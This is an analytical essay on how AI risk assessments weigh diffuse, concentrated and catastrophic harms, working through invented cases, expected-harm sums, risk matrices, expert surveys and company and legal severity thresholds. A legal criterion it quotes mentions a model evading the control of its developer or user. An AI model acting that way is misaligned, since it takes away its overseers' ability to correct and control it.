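# Aggregate and Concentrated Harm in AI Risk Assessment

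## Three patterns of harm and why ranking them is hard

AI risk assessment estimates what harm an AI system could do, to whom, and how likely that harm is, so that a company, a regulator or a public body can decide what to prevent first. *Harm* here means the damage itself, such as an injury, a lost income or a false arrest. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines *risk* as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* similarly distinguishes "AI incidents", which are actual harms, from "AI hazards", which are potential ones.

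Attention and money are limited, so someone also has to rank the harms. An AI system can waste a few minutes for each of a hundred million people, wreck the finances of a few thousand, or slightly raise the chance of an attack that kills tens of thousands. Almost everyone would take each of these harms seriously, but people disagree about which to deal with first, and the methods that companies and governments use produce different rankings.

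### Loss, number, probability and identity

Four factors are enough to distinguish the three patterns: how much each person loses, how many people lose, how probable the loss is, and whether anyone can identify the victims in advance. *Diffuse harm* is a small loss to each of very many people, which may add up to a large total. *Concentrated harm* is a severe loss to each member of a small or identifiable group. *Catastrophic harm* is a severe loss to many people at once, and lawmakers and researchers usually set the threshold for it as a number of deaths or a sum of money.

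Probability appears in none of these definitions, but it matters a great deal when people compare the harms. Most of the diffuse and concentrated harms in dispute are happening now or have already happened. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) points to the Dutch childcare-benefits case, in which a risk-prediction system wrongly marked thousands of families as frauds. The catastrophes that AI companies plan for, such as a mass-casualty biological attack carried out with a model's help, have not happened. Ranking the two may therefore mean weighing a certain, concentrated harm against a catastrophe that is only possible.

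Ranking is also hard because "large-scale harm" can mean either many slight losses or many grave ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Any defect in a popular assistant is therefore large-scale in the number of people it affects, even if it is trivial for each of them.

The same ambiguity appears in rating scales. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a five-level severity scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and then revise their answers. For physical harm, the scale counts 1 to 99 casualties as "substantial", up to a million deaths as "severe", and more than a million as "catastrophic". For privacy, a breach that exposes more than a million people also counts as "severe",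 so a leak of 1.1 million customer records gets the same rating as several hundred thousand deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at each level might not be equivalent. Part of the problem is that the scale uses "severity" for both how bad a harm is for a person who suffers it and how many people it reaches. It is clearer to call the first *severity* and the second *scope*.

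The Delphi scale also counts a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and a billion people who each lost a little over $100 would reach that figure without anyone being ruined. One panellist wrote that AI-assisted financial scams already exceed the catastrophic level, which the panellist put at $20 billion a year. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). An attack that killed 50,000 people would be far over the Californian threshold but still one level short of the top of the Delphi scale.

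### Identified and statistical victims

The least obvious of the four quantities is whether anyone can identify the victims beforehand, a question with its own literature in ethics and economics. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* gives the example of Jessica McClure, an *identified victim* who fell into a Texas well as a child in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 in donations. A *statistical victim* is the person who, judging by traffic records, will be in a serious car accident tomorrow. That person is just as real, but nobody knows yet who it is. It is commonly believed that people will spend more to save identified victims than to save an equal number of statistical ones, and Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) looked for the causes of this effect in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*.

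Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* examines whether the preference for saving an identified person is defensible. In its example, one trapped miner will die unless the owners pay for a rescue. The same money would buy safety measures that cut the risk of death for each of 100 other miners by almost one percentage point. Together, those reductions would save almost one life in expectation, about the same as the rescue. Stefánsson reports that the public and policymakers tend to favour the identified person, but that philosophers disagree. Some see a moral reason for the preference, while others would look only at the expected number of lives saved.

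Stefánsson favors saving the trapped miner, arguing that an increase in a person's chance of survival matters more morally the lower that chance already is. On this view, raising one miner's chance from zero to near certainty outweighs small increases for a hundred people who would probably have lived anyway. Stefánsson also raises a problem for this view, which is that if the owners leave the mine unsafe, the expected result is another trapped miner later.

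Identification comes in degrees. *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis* argues that how far the lives at stake in a deadly risk are "statistical" or "identified" depends on what people know about how the risk differs from one person to the next. Groups can be identified as well as individuals, and the definition of the bias that Stefánsson quotes covers "persons and groups identified as those at high risk of great harm". A welfare office cannot name the families whom a model will wrongly accuse next year, but if it knows that the model flags one minority more often than everyone else, it knows which group most of those families will belong to. A developer or agency that never breaks down its error rates by group will see only statistical victims. This is a problem for anyone who gives identified victims priority, because it gives developers and agencies a reason not to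 check.

### Three invented cases

This section compares three invented cases on a single scale. A death counts as 1,000,000 points and each point is worth $10, so a death is equivalent to $10 million.

In Case A, an AI assistant makes small errors that cause its 150 million users to each lose 1 point, worth $10. The loss might be a wrong fare or half an hour spent undoing bad advice. In Case B, a public agency uses a model to detect benefits fraud, and the model's false accusations ruin 2,000 families, most of them from one minority. Each family loses 20,000 points, or $200,000, which is a fiftieth of the value placed on a death. The losses in these two cases are certain. In Case C, a new model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 50,000 of the 50 million people exposed to it.

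| | Case A: assistant's errors | Case B: benefits-fraud model | Case C: added chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Diffuse | Concentrated | Catastrophic |
| Loss to each victim | 1 point ($10) | 20,000 points ($200,000) per family | 1,000,000 points (death) |
| Number of victims | 150 million users | 2,000 families | 50,000 of 50 million exposed |
| Probability | Certain | Certain | 1 in 10,000 each year |
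| Known in advance? | Yes, every user | In part: mostly one minority | No |

The victims in Case C are purely statistical. If the risk falls evenly on everyone exposed, each person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying if an attack happens, and a 1-in-10-million chance each year of dying in one. In Case A, the company could in principle list every person harmed, but none of them has lost much.

The point values are assumptions that nobody has measured, and there is reason to doubt that anyone could measure them precisely. Vei and colleagues argue that numerical severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary. They cite earlier work in which curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, gave different ratings to the same incident. They propose ranking harms by severity without claiming to know how much worse one rank is than the next.

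This caution is sensible, but with a ranking alone, a reader can place a family's ruin above a wasted half-hour and still not know how many wasted half-hours, if any number, would be as bad as one ruin. Comparing the cases depends on the answer. Points make an answer possible, and a reader who thinks ruin deserves 200,000 points instead of 20,000 can multiply Case B's total by ten.

Two simplifications are more questionable than the exchange rate. Case B treats each family as a single victim, although a family of four contains four people who may lose very different things. In Case A, every user loses the same amount, but an average loss of 1 point across 150 million users could also mean that 150 users died and nobody else lost anything.

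Real harms at this scale probably lie between those extremes. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. The estimate does not establish that the chatbot caused any of these risk factors. But if it made matters worse for even some of these users, a harm that looks slight on average would include a good deal of severe harm to particular people.

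### Uneven evidence

Better data would help, but the three patterns are not equally easy to record. Much of what researchers know about AI harm comes from databases of reported incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the two databases it uses define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over time are unlikely to appear. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate the severity of each reported incident, carries a similar warning and lists labour displacement among the harms it misses. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) finds that a collection of 1,331 incidents involving children is also skewed towards acute and legally visible events, and away from harms such as growing dependency or subtle persuasion.

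Gomez and colleagues call such harms *standing conditions*, meaning ongoing, low-severity harms across large populations, with no clear start or single incident to isolate. A low count of diffuse harms in an incident database is therefore weak evidence that they are rare or small.

Concentrated harms are better documented, though often late. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an algorithm in Arkansas that set home-care hours for people with disabilities. It miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the programme's beneficiaries. Despite continuing complaints, neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

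No such record exists for catastrophes, so assessors rely on expert opinion. In the Delphi study, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as a summary of expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. The estimates also cover whole categories of risk across the world, whereas Case C needs the much smaller amount of risk that one model adds. The 1-in-10,000 figure is probably the least reliable number in the three cases, and no incident database could correct it.

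### The documents and the four approaches

Assessments of these harms appear in several kinds of document, and it matters who writes them. A *risk framework* sets out how an organisation will find, rate and respond to risks. Standards bodies write general ones, such as ISO 31000, which applies to any industry. AI companies write their own, which Bengio and colleagues call Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The core is usually a set of if-then commitments, in which the company promises to add stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability.

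A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack. Developers run most of these tests themselves, sometimes with outside testers, and use the results when deciding whether to release a model. The tests are far more relevant to Case C than to Case B. A fraud-detection model can ruin families without being especially capable, and Hoffmann, who studied more than 200 real incidents, concluded that harm to date correlates only weakly with how capable the model is.

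An *impact assessment* begins with a planned use and the people it will affect. The main European legal example here is the *fundamental rights impact assessment* (FRIA) in the EU AI Act. The text of the law, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, places this duty on certain deployers, meaning organisations that put a system to use, although Bengio and colleagues describe it as a duty of developers. These deployers include public bodies and private firms that provide public services. If the model in Case B counted as high-risk under the Act, the agency would have to write the assessment, not the company that built the model.

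These documents draw on four approaches to ranking harms. An assessor can sum *expected harm* by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results across everyone affected; Saeri and colleagues read ISO 31000 as advising something close to this. Most company frameworks instead use a *severity threshold*, a level of harm below which their special duties do not apply. In a *rights-based assessment*, the assessor asks whose rights a system interferes with and whether anyone could justify the interference to those people. Under *limited aggregation*, an approach from moral philosophy, many smaller harms can outweigh a larger one only if they are close enough to it in severity.

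## Adding up expected harm across everyone affected

The most direct way to rank the three cases is to add up their expected harm, with each possible loss multiplied by its probability, across everyone affected:

Expected harm = Σₒ P(o) × Σᵢ L(i, o)

P(o) is the probability of outcome o, and L(i, o) is the number of points that person i loses if o happens. Over one year, the three cases score as follows.

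| | Probability × victims × loss | Expected harm | Equivalent in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: assistant's errors | 1 × 150,000,000 × 1 | 150 million points | 150 |
| Case B: benefits-fraud model | 1 × 2,000 × 20,000 | 40 million points | 40 |
| Case C: added chance of attack | 1/10,000 × 50,000 × 1,000,000 | 5 million points | 5 |

Case A ranks first by a wide margin. If each harm cost the same to prevent and there were money to prevent only one, an assessor using this method would fix the assistant's errors and let the agency ruin 2,000 families. Many people will reject the method for this reason. Its defenders think this is a mistake, and their arguments are surprisingly hard to answer.

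### Why count small losses at all

The basic argument for adding up harm is that everyone counts equally. If one user's loss of $10 matters a little, the next user's matters just as much, and there is no obvious point at which another user's loss stops adding to the total. If a company can fix only one of two otherwise identical bugs, it should fix the one that affects two million people rather than the one that affects one million, because the total loss is greater.

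Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, extends this reasoning to the uncomfortable conclusion that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one premature death. Most people believe that no number of headaches would be. A sprained ankle is worse than a headache, but hardly anyone thinks that one sprain is worse than billions of headaches. Similarly, a broken ankle is worse than a sprain, but enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle. The steps continue through increasingly serious injuries to a severe mutilation, which would be worse than one death if enough people suffered it. Norcross connects these steps using transitivity, the principle that if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, X is worse than Z.

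Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the comparisons in the chain or give up transitivity. Rejecting the comparison involving death means holding that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, and Norcross doubts that anyone seriously believes this. To show the problem with giving up transitivity, he imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whatever the driver chooses, another option would have been better.

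The chain may have a gap. Even if enough cases of each injury would outweigh one case of something slightly worse, the steps could keep shrinking and never reach death, just as the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 never reaches 1. A short list of actual injuries would close the gap, but each step would then be larger and easier to dispute. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, argues that the main argument depends on a false assumption. Dorsey (2009) accepts that the argument is valid but rejects its conclusion and defends the view that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life.

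Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives a shorter argument that bears directly on Cases A and C. Most people would say it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill about five of them. It also seems better for five million people each to run that risk than to each have a moderate headache for 24 hours. Together, these two judgements imply that one death is better than five million headaches.

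The point scale used for the three cases works the same way. A one-in-a-million chance of death is 1 point, the same as each assistant user's loss, and the 1-in-10-million yearly risk to each person in Case C is 0.1 points. For someone who uses the assistant and is also exposed to the attack, the expected loss from the assistant is therefore ten times the expected loss from the attack. If the scale is right, that person should want the assistant fixed first.

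Norcross's 1997 paper also uses a real example, a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the US. The limit would almost certainly save many lives and make travel somewhat less convenient, but few people think the government is obliged to impose it. Norcross examines eight possible differences between this case and killing someone to stop headaches, and rejects all of them. He rejects the argument that people on the road have accepted the risk, because many of the victims are children and others die from the extra air pollution without ever going near a car. He also rejects the argument that a government that allows fast driving only lets people die and does not kill them. His counterexample is a man who is carrying the only headache cure to a neighbouring town and leaves a baby to drown so that he can catch his train. Few people would excuse the man, even though he kills nobody.

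Carlson calls the analogy with headaches dubious. For AI risk, at least, it supports some comparisons much better than others. It fits the comparison between Case A and Case C, where very many people bear either a small loss or a small risk. Case B is closer to the drowning baby, because 2,000 families are ruined, most other people run little risk of ruin, and the agency itself does the damage. One could agree that 150 million small losses are worse in total than 2,000 ruined families and still deny that the agency is permitted to ruin those families. Norcross allows for this position, and addresses the argument to consequentialists, who judge an act only by how good its results are.

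### Risk matrices and Cox's proof

Few organisations calculate the full sum, but many use something like it. In its AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Saeri and colleagues note that NIST also tells organisations to triage their risks.

The usual tool is a *risk matrix*, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. An assessor places each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour, from green to red, sets the risk's priority. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes the tables' popularity to their simplicity, traffic-light colours and long use. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found them used in fields as different as terrorism analysis and highway construction, but found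 little research on whether they improve decisions.

A matrix with a single "severity" axis can mix up severity and scope, as the Delphi scale does. Case A rates as trivial if the axis measures the loss to each victim and very serious if it measures the total loss.

Cox also proved that a risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order. A simple matrix might divide probability and loss into two bands each, with "high" meaning a probability of at least 50% or a loss of at least 100 million points. A risk that is high on both is red, one that is high on only one is amber, and one that is low on both is green.

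| | Probability | Loss if it happens | Colour | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk X | 60% | 30 million points | Amber | 18 million points |
| Risk Y | 40% | 70 million points | Green | 28 million points |
| Risk Z | 15% | 120 million points | Amber | 18 million points |

Risk Y has the largest expected harm but the lowest priority. In these numbers, probability falls by one percentage point for every extra 2 million points of loss. Whenever risks follow this formula, every green risk has an expected harm above 25 million points and every amber risk has 25 million or less. An assessor who trusted the colours would get every comparison between green and amber wrong, which is worse than guessing at random. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that this can happen when probability falls as impact rises. AI harms probably follow that pattern to some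 extent, since wrong fares are much more common than mass-casualty attacks.

Julian Talbot (2018) lists Cox's findings but still considers matrices effective for getting timely results from a risk workshop and for presenting data. That is a reasonable case for using a matrix to start a discussion, but not for using its colours to divide a budget. Cox's result is not an argument against expected harm itself, because he tests the colours against the quantitative size of each risk and finds that they fail to match it.

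### Probabilistic risk assessment when the probabilities are poor

Engineers in some industries go further and estimate the numbers. Their method, *probabilistic risk assessment*, became prominent in the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power and chemical manufacturing. For a nuclear plant, analysts trace the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core, estimate how likely each one is, and add safeguards where they would help most.

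*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI. An assessor starts from features of the system, such as its capabilities and knowledge of particular domains, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. The assessor then assigns each scenario a likelihood band and a severity band, and records the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card for the whole system.

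Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the probability of harm is much harder for AI than for a reactor. Analysts can calculate a power grid's reliability from the known failure rates of its generators and transformers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered, and the worst outcomes have no historical record. For these reasons, they use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities.

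Broad bands avoid false precision, but they may be too coarse to settle a ranking. Suppose an assessor puts Case C's probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and its severity between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. The expected harm could then be anything from 1 million to 100 million points. Case B, at 40 million, falls inside that range, so the assessor could not tell which case is worse.

Doubt about a probability can also raise the expected harm. An assessor might be 90% confident that the annual chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 but think there is a 10% chance that it is really 1 in 100. The weighted average is about 1 in 900, which raises Case C from 5 million points to 54.5 million and puts it above Case B. Almost all of the increase comes from the less likely estimate, which also has less evidence behind it. Critics of expected-harm reasoning can fairly object that the ranking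 may depend on a number nobody can check.

The usual reply is that every other method also relies on a view about how likely the catastrophe is, and that adding up expected harm at least forces the assessor to state it. A critic can then ask how wrong that estimate would have to be to change the result. Case C overtakes Case B if the chance of an attack is more than eight times the original estimate, and overtakes Case A if it is more than thirty times. For a risk this poorly understood, an eightfold error is quite believable and a thirtyfold error can't be ruled out. These multiples seem more informative than the score of 5 million points.

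### What the Delphi panel estimated

The largest recent attempt to compare AI risks on one scale is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. The experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

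Five risks had the highest average severity if organisations and governments carry on as they are.

| | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

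The panel expected "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards to lower the severity of all 24 risks. Even with these safeguards, the panel still put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for every risk, and above 10% for five of them: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

These figures include catastrophes other than mass death. The full scale, which MIT FutureTech publishes, covers ten kinds of harm, and an outcome is catastrophic if it reaches the top level on any of them. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would a total surveillance state, systemic oppression at a global scale or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the panel's average estimate for all of these outcomes combined. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian "lock-in" might be closer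 in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The average severity scores do not measure expected harm either. If an outcome could involve several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied, so a second or third kind of harm did not raise the score. The averages also treat the five levels as evenly spaced, although they are not. A risk certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of "negligible" and "catastrophic" harm. For physical harm, the first means at most 99 deaths and the second means more than 500,000 in expectation. An assessor adding up expected harm would therefore rank the second risk far higher.

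The probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasters in tournaments have estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, though these estimates are lower partly because the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, as 800 million deaths.

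Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to name the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI, a good example of diffuse harm, ranked eighth of the 24 risks on that question but twentieth for severity. The researchers suggest that the experts may have found it more salient, or cared about something the severity scale does not fully capture.

### Deciding what counts as a loss

Before anyone can add up losses, they have to decide what each person has lost, and compared with what. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2023), in *Quantifying Harm*, offer a formal answer. They assign a number, called a utility, to how good each outcome is for a person, and set a *default utility*, the level that the person could reasonably expect. If an action causes an outcome, the harm is:

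Harm = max(0, min(default utility, utility of the alternative outcome) − utility of the actual outcome)

The harm is how far the person ends up below the default or below what would have happened otherwise, whichever is lower. If the person ends up at or above that level, the harm is zero. One of their examples is a waiter who expects a 20% tip on a $100 bill from a customer with only $5 in cash. A $5 tip does the waiter no harm, because nothing better was possible, but a $1 tip does $4 of harm.

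The total harm in Case A depends heavily on the choice of default. Suppose the assistant's errors leave each user 1 point worse off than a properly working assistant would, and having no assistant would leave them 2 points worse off. If the default is a properly working assistant, each user suffers 1 point of harm and the total is 150 million. If the default is life without the assistant, nobody falls below it and the total is zero. A company would benefit from the second default, which would excuse almost any defect in a useful product. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for setting defaults, and say more empirical and philosophical work is needed to find out what determines them.

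They also allow benefits to be counted separately from harms, which matters to companies like Anthropic that weigh a model's risks against its benefits. In their framework, the default can be a range instead of a single level, with harm below the range and benefit above it.

Beckers and colleagues first multiply the harm in each possible situation by its probability, as in the expected-harm formula. They then consider replacing the probabilities with weighted ones that reflect how people react to risk. In one example, a driverless car that drives at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip, while one that drives at 80% of the limit has half that chance but arrives later. With the values they assign, the slower car has the lower expected harm. People still prefer the faster car, which Beckers and colleagues explain by supposing that people treat the chance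 of death as zero.

They use the same idea to reply to Norcross's argument from small risks. People accept a one-in-a-million risk to avoid a headache when the risk comes from a familiar activity, such as driving to a pharmacy, but reject the same risk when it comes from poisonous gas leaking over their city. Norcross therefore combines two judgements about risks that people weigh differently, so his conclusion about death and headaches no longer follows.

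This is a plausible account of how people think but a poor guide to ranking AI harms, because Case C could count for almost nothing or for far more than 5 million points depending on how frightening the attack seemed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which led to a significant increase in deaths. Beckers and colleagues cite this example themselves, and leave policymakers to strike a balance between how people weigh risks and how they should.

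### Who bears the loss

The expected-harm formula has no term for how a loss is spread. Case B would score the same 40 million points if the model cost 40 million people $10 each instead of ruining 2,000 families. It would also score the same whether the families came from one minority or from the whole population. Beckers and colleagues make this point with two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Most people would object much more strongly if all 1,000 were poor African-Americans than if they were selected at random.

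Their remedy is a penalty. The assessor lists in advance the groups that a policy should not single out. If the average harm within one of those groups exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount, β, the assessor adds a fixed number of points, α, to the total. Suppose that the agency in Case B deals with a million families. The minority makes up 100,000 of those families and 1,500 of the 2,000 that were ruined. The average loss is then 300 points per minority family, against 40 points per family overall. If β is 100, the penalty applies, and any α above 110 million points gives Case B a higher total than Case A.

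The penalty is easy to apply, but it is the same size whether a policy barely exceeds the limit or ruins the whole group. When every available policy harms some listed group, the penalty cancels out and the assessor is back to comparing plain sums. It also protects only the groups that the people drawing up the list thought to include.

AI Harmonics, the framework by Vei and colleagues, mainly measures how harm is distributed. It adapts the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Vei and colleagues used 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, to count how often each type of harm affected each of nine groups. They ranked harm to these groups from least to most severe: artists, subjects, business, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government, and the general public. A type of harm scores closer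 to 1 the more often it affects groups near the severe end of this ranking. Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest at 0.51.

The score, which Vei and colleagues describe as a measure of concentration, is the average rank of the affected groups, minus one half, divided by nine. Averaging ranks treats the steps between them as equal, which fits poorly with the framework's aim of using only their order. The score also leaves out probability, the number of people harmed, and how badly an incident hurt each of them. If each case is treated as its own type of harm, Case A (users) scores 0.61, Case B (a vulnerable group) scores 0.72, and Case C (the general public) scores 0.94. This is the exact reverse of the ranking by expected harm, and it depends entirely on the order of the groups.

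Vei and colleagues tested how much the order of the groups matters. Swapping neighbouring groups up to five times barely changed the ranking of harm types. But when they allowed any order, the score for political and economic harm could range from 0.13 to 0.86. The results are therefore stable only for people who roughly agree about which groups matter most.

*Equity weights* are a simpler correction that keeps the expected-harm formula. The assessor multiplies each person's loss by a weight, larger for some people than for others, before adding it to the total. One reason for unequal weights is that money matters more to people who have less of it. At $10 a point, a $200,000 loss is 20,000 points for any family, but it would probably do far more damage to a family on benefits than to a rich one. The original points therefore understate the poorer family's loss, and the weight corrects them.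 Another reason is the moral view that harm to the worst off should count for more, even when the points already measure each person's suffering accurately.

Either way, a weight of 3.75 on the families' losses brings Case B level with Case A. Defenders of aggregation can fairly say that this answers the charge of indifference, since assessors can give more weight to the people they think deserve priority. But it is hard to justify one weight over another when a modest change reverses the ranking. Enough small harms can also still outweigh the families' losses. With a weight of 10, Case B rises to 400 million points, but Case A would come first again if the assistant had more than 400 million users. An assessor who believes that no number of wrong fares could be worse than ruining 2,000 families cannot express that belief with any finite weight.

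## Acting on harm above a severity threshold

In their safety frameworks, the companies that build the most capable AI models set a severity threshold rather than trying to weigh small harms, such as a wrong fare, against deaths. They take on special duties only for risks that could reach the threshold, no matter how likely smaller risks are.

Numerical thresholds combine severity with scope, as the Delphi scale does, so enough small losses can reach a threshold that the ruin of a single family never can. This method therefore doesn't quite suit someone who thinks that no number of wrong fares could be worse than ruining 2,000 families.

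### Why companies set the bar high

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the most direct argument for a high severity threshold. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it also deals with many lesser harms, but set a high bar in this document so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Without such a bar, a team that has scams, wrong answers and complaints to handle every day could neglect the risk of an attack that has never happened. Anthropic similarly keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

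Another argument is that nobody can learn to prevent a catastrophe by trial and error. A company can release an assistant, find out that it misquotes fares, and fix it, but it cannot wait for an epidemic to learn which safeguards it needs. OpenAI accepts that experience with past models is an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards before they first occur. This is a good reason to act early on irreversible harms, but a weaker reason to define them by their total size, since a family that loses its home and savings to a false accusation may never recover either.

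The companies also prefer risks they can test for. A developer can check before release whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen, but it can't check how a welfare office will treat the people a model flags. OpenAI makes this an explicit condition. It tracks a capability most closely only if the capability creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
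- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would reach the framework's threshold.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement currently meet OpenAI's criteria. The requirement that harm be either sudden or infeasible to remedy matters a great deal for diffuse harm. If a billion people each lost $300 over several years, the total of $300 billion would be large enough for OpenAI's severity threshold. But the loss would build up slowly, so the capability behind it would not qualify if someone could feasibly remedy the loss.

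### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, uses much lower figures. The risks of severe harm it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an account of how it meets specific legal duties.

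One of the laws in question is California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done at least one of the following:

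- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's wording is slightly narrower than California's on one point, because it mentions only deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries. This may make little difference, since OpenAI lists the 50 deaths as an example of what its definition includes.

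The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended Act uses California's figures.

Anthropic's policy sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk". Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, uses the term in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition in a separate compliance document.

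Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes two levels of harm. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, concern "severe" harm. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google doesn't define "severe" or "significant" with a number, even in the glossary.

| | Deaths or injuries | Money | Single incident? |
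|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No such condition |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Yes |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No number | No number | No such condition |
| Google, April 2026 | No number | No number | No such condition |

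If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's older threshold is about 40 times the newer one for deaths and 200 times for money. The two thresholds also imply different exchange rates between financial and physical harm. California's figures pair $1 billion with 50 people, or $20 million per person, while the Preparedness Framework pairs $200 billion with 2,000 people, or $100 million per person. OpenAI and the California legislature may not have intended to set a rate, but anyone who uses these thresholds to compare financial and physical harm is applying one.

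### Scoring the three cases

Only Case C, the added chance of an attack that kills 50,000 people, is clearly in scope. It exceeds California's threshold and both of OpenAI's, and Google would very likely call it severe. Anthropic's policy leaves slightly more room for doubt. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19, which has killed more than 7 million people by official counts. Case C's death toll would be less than 1% of that. But Anthropic has a separate threshold for known weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and Case C would probably fall under it.

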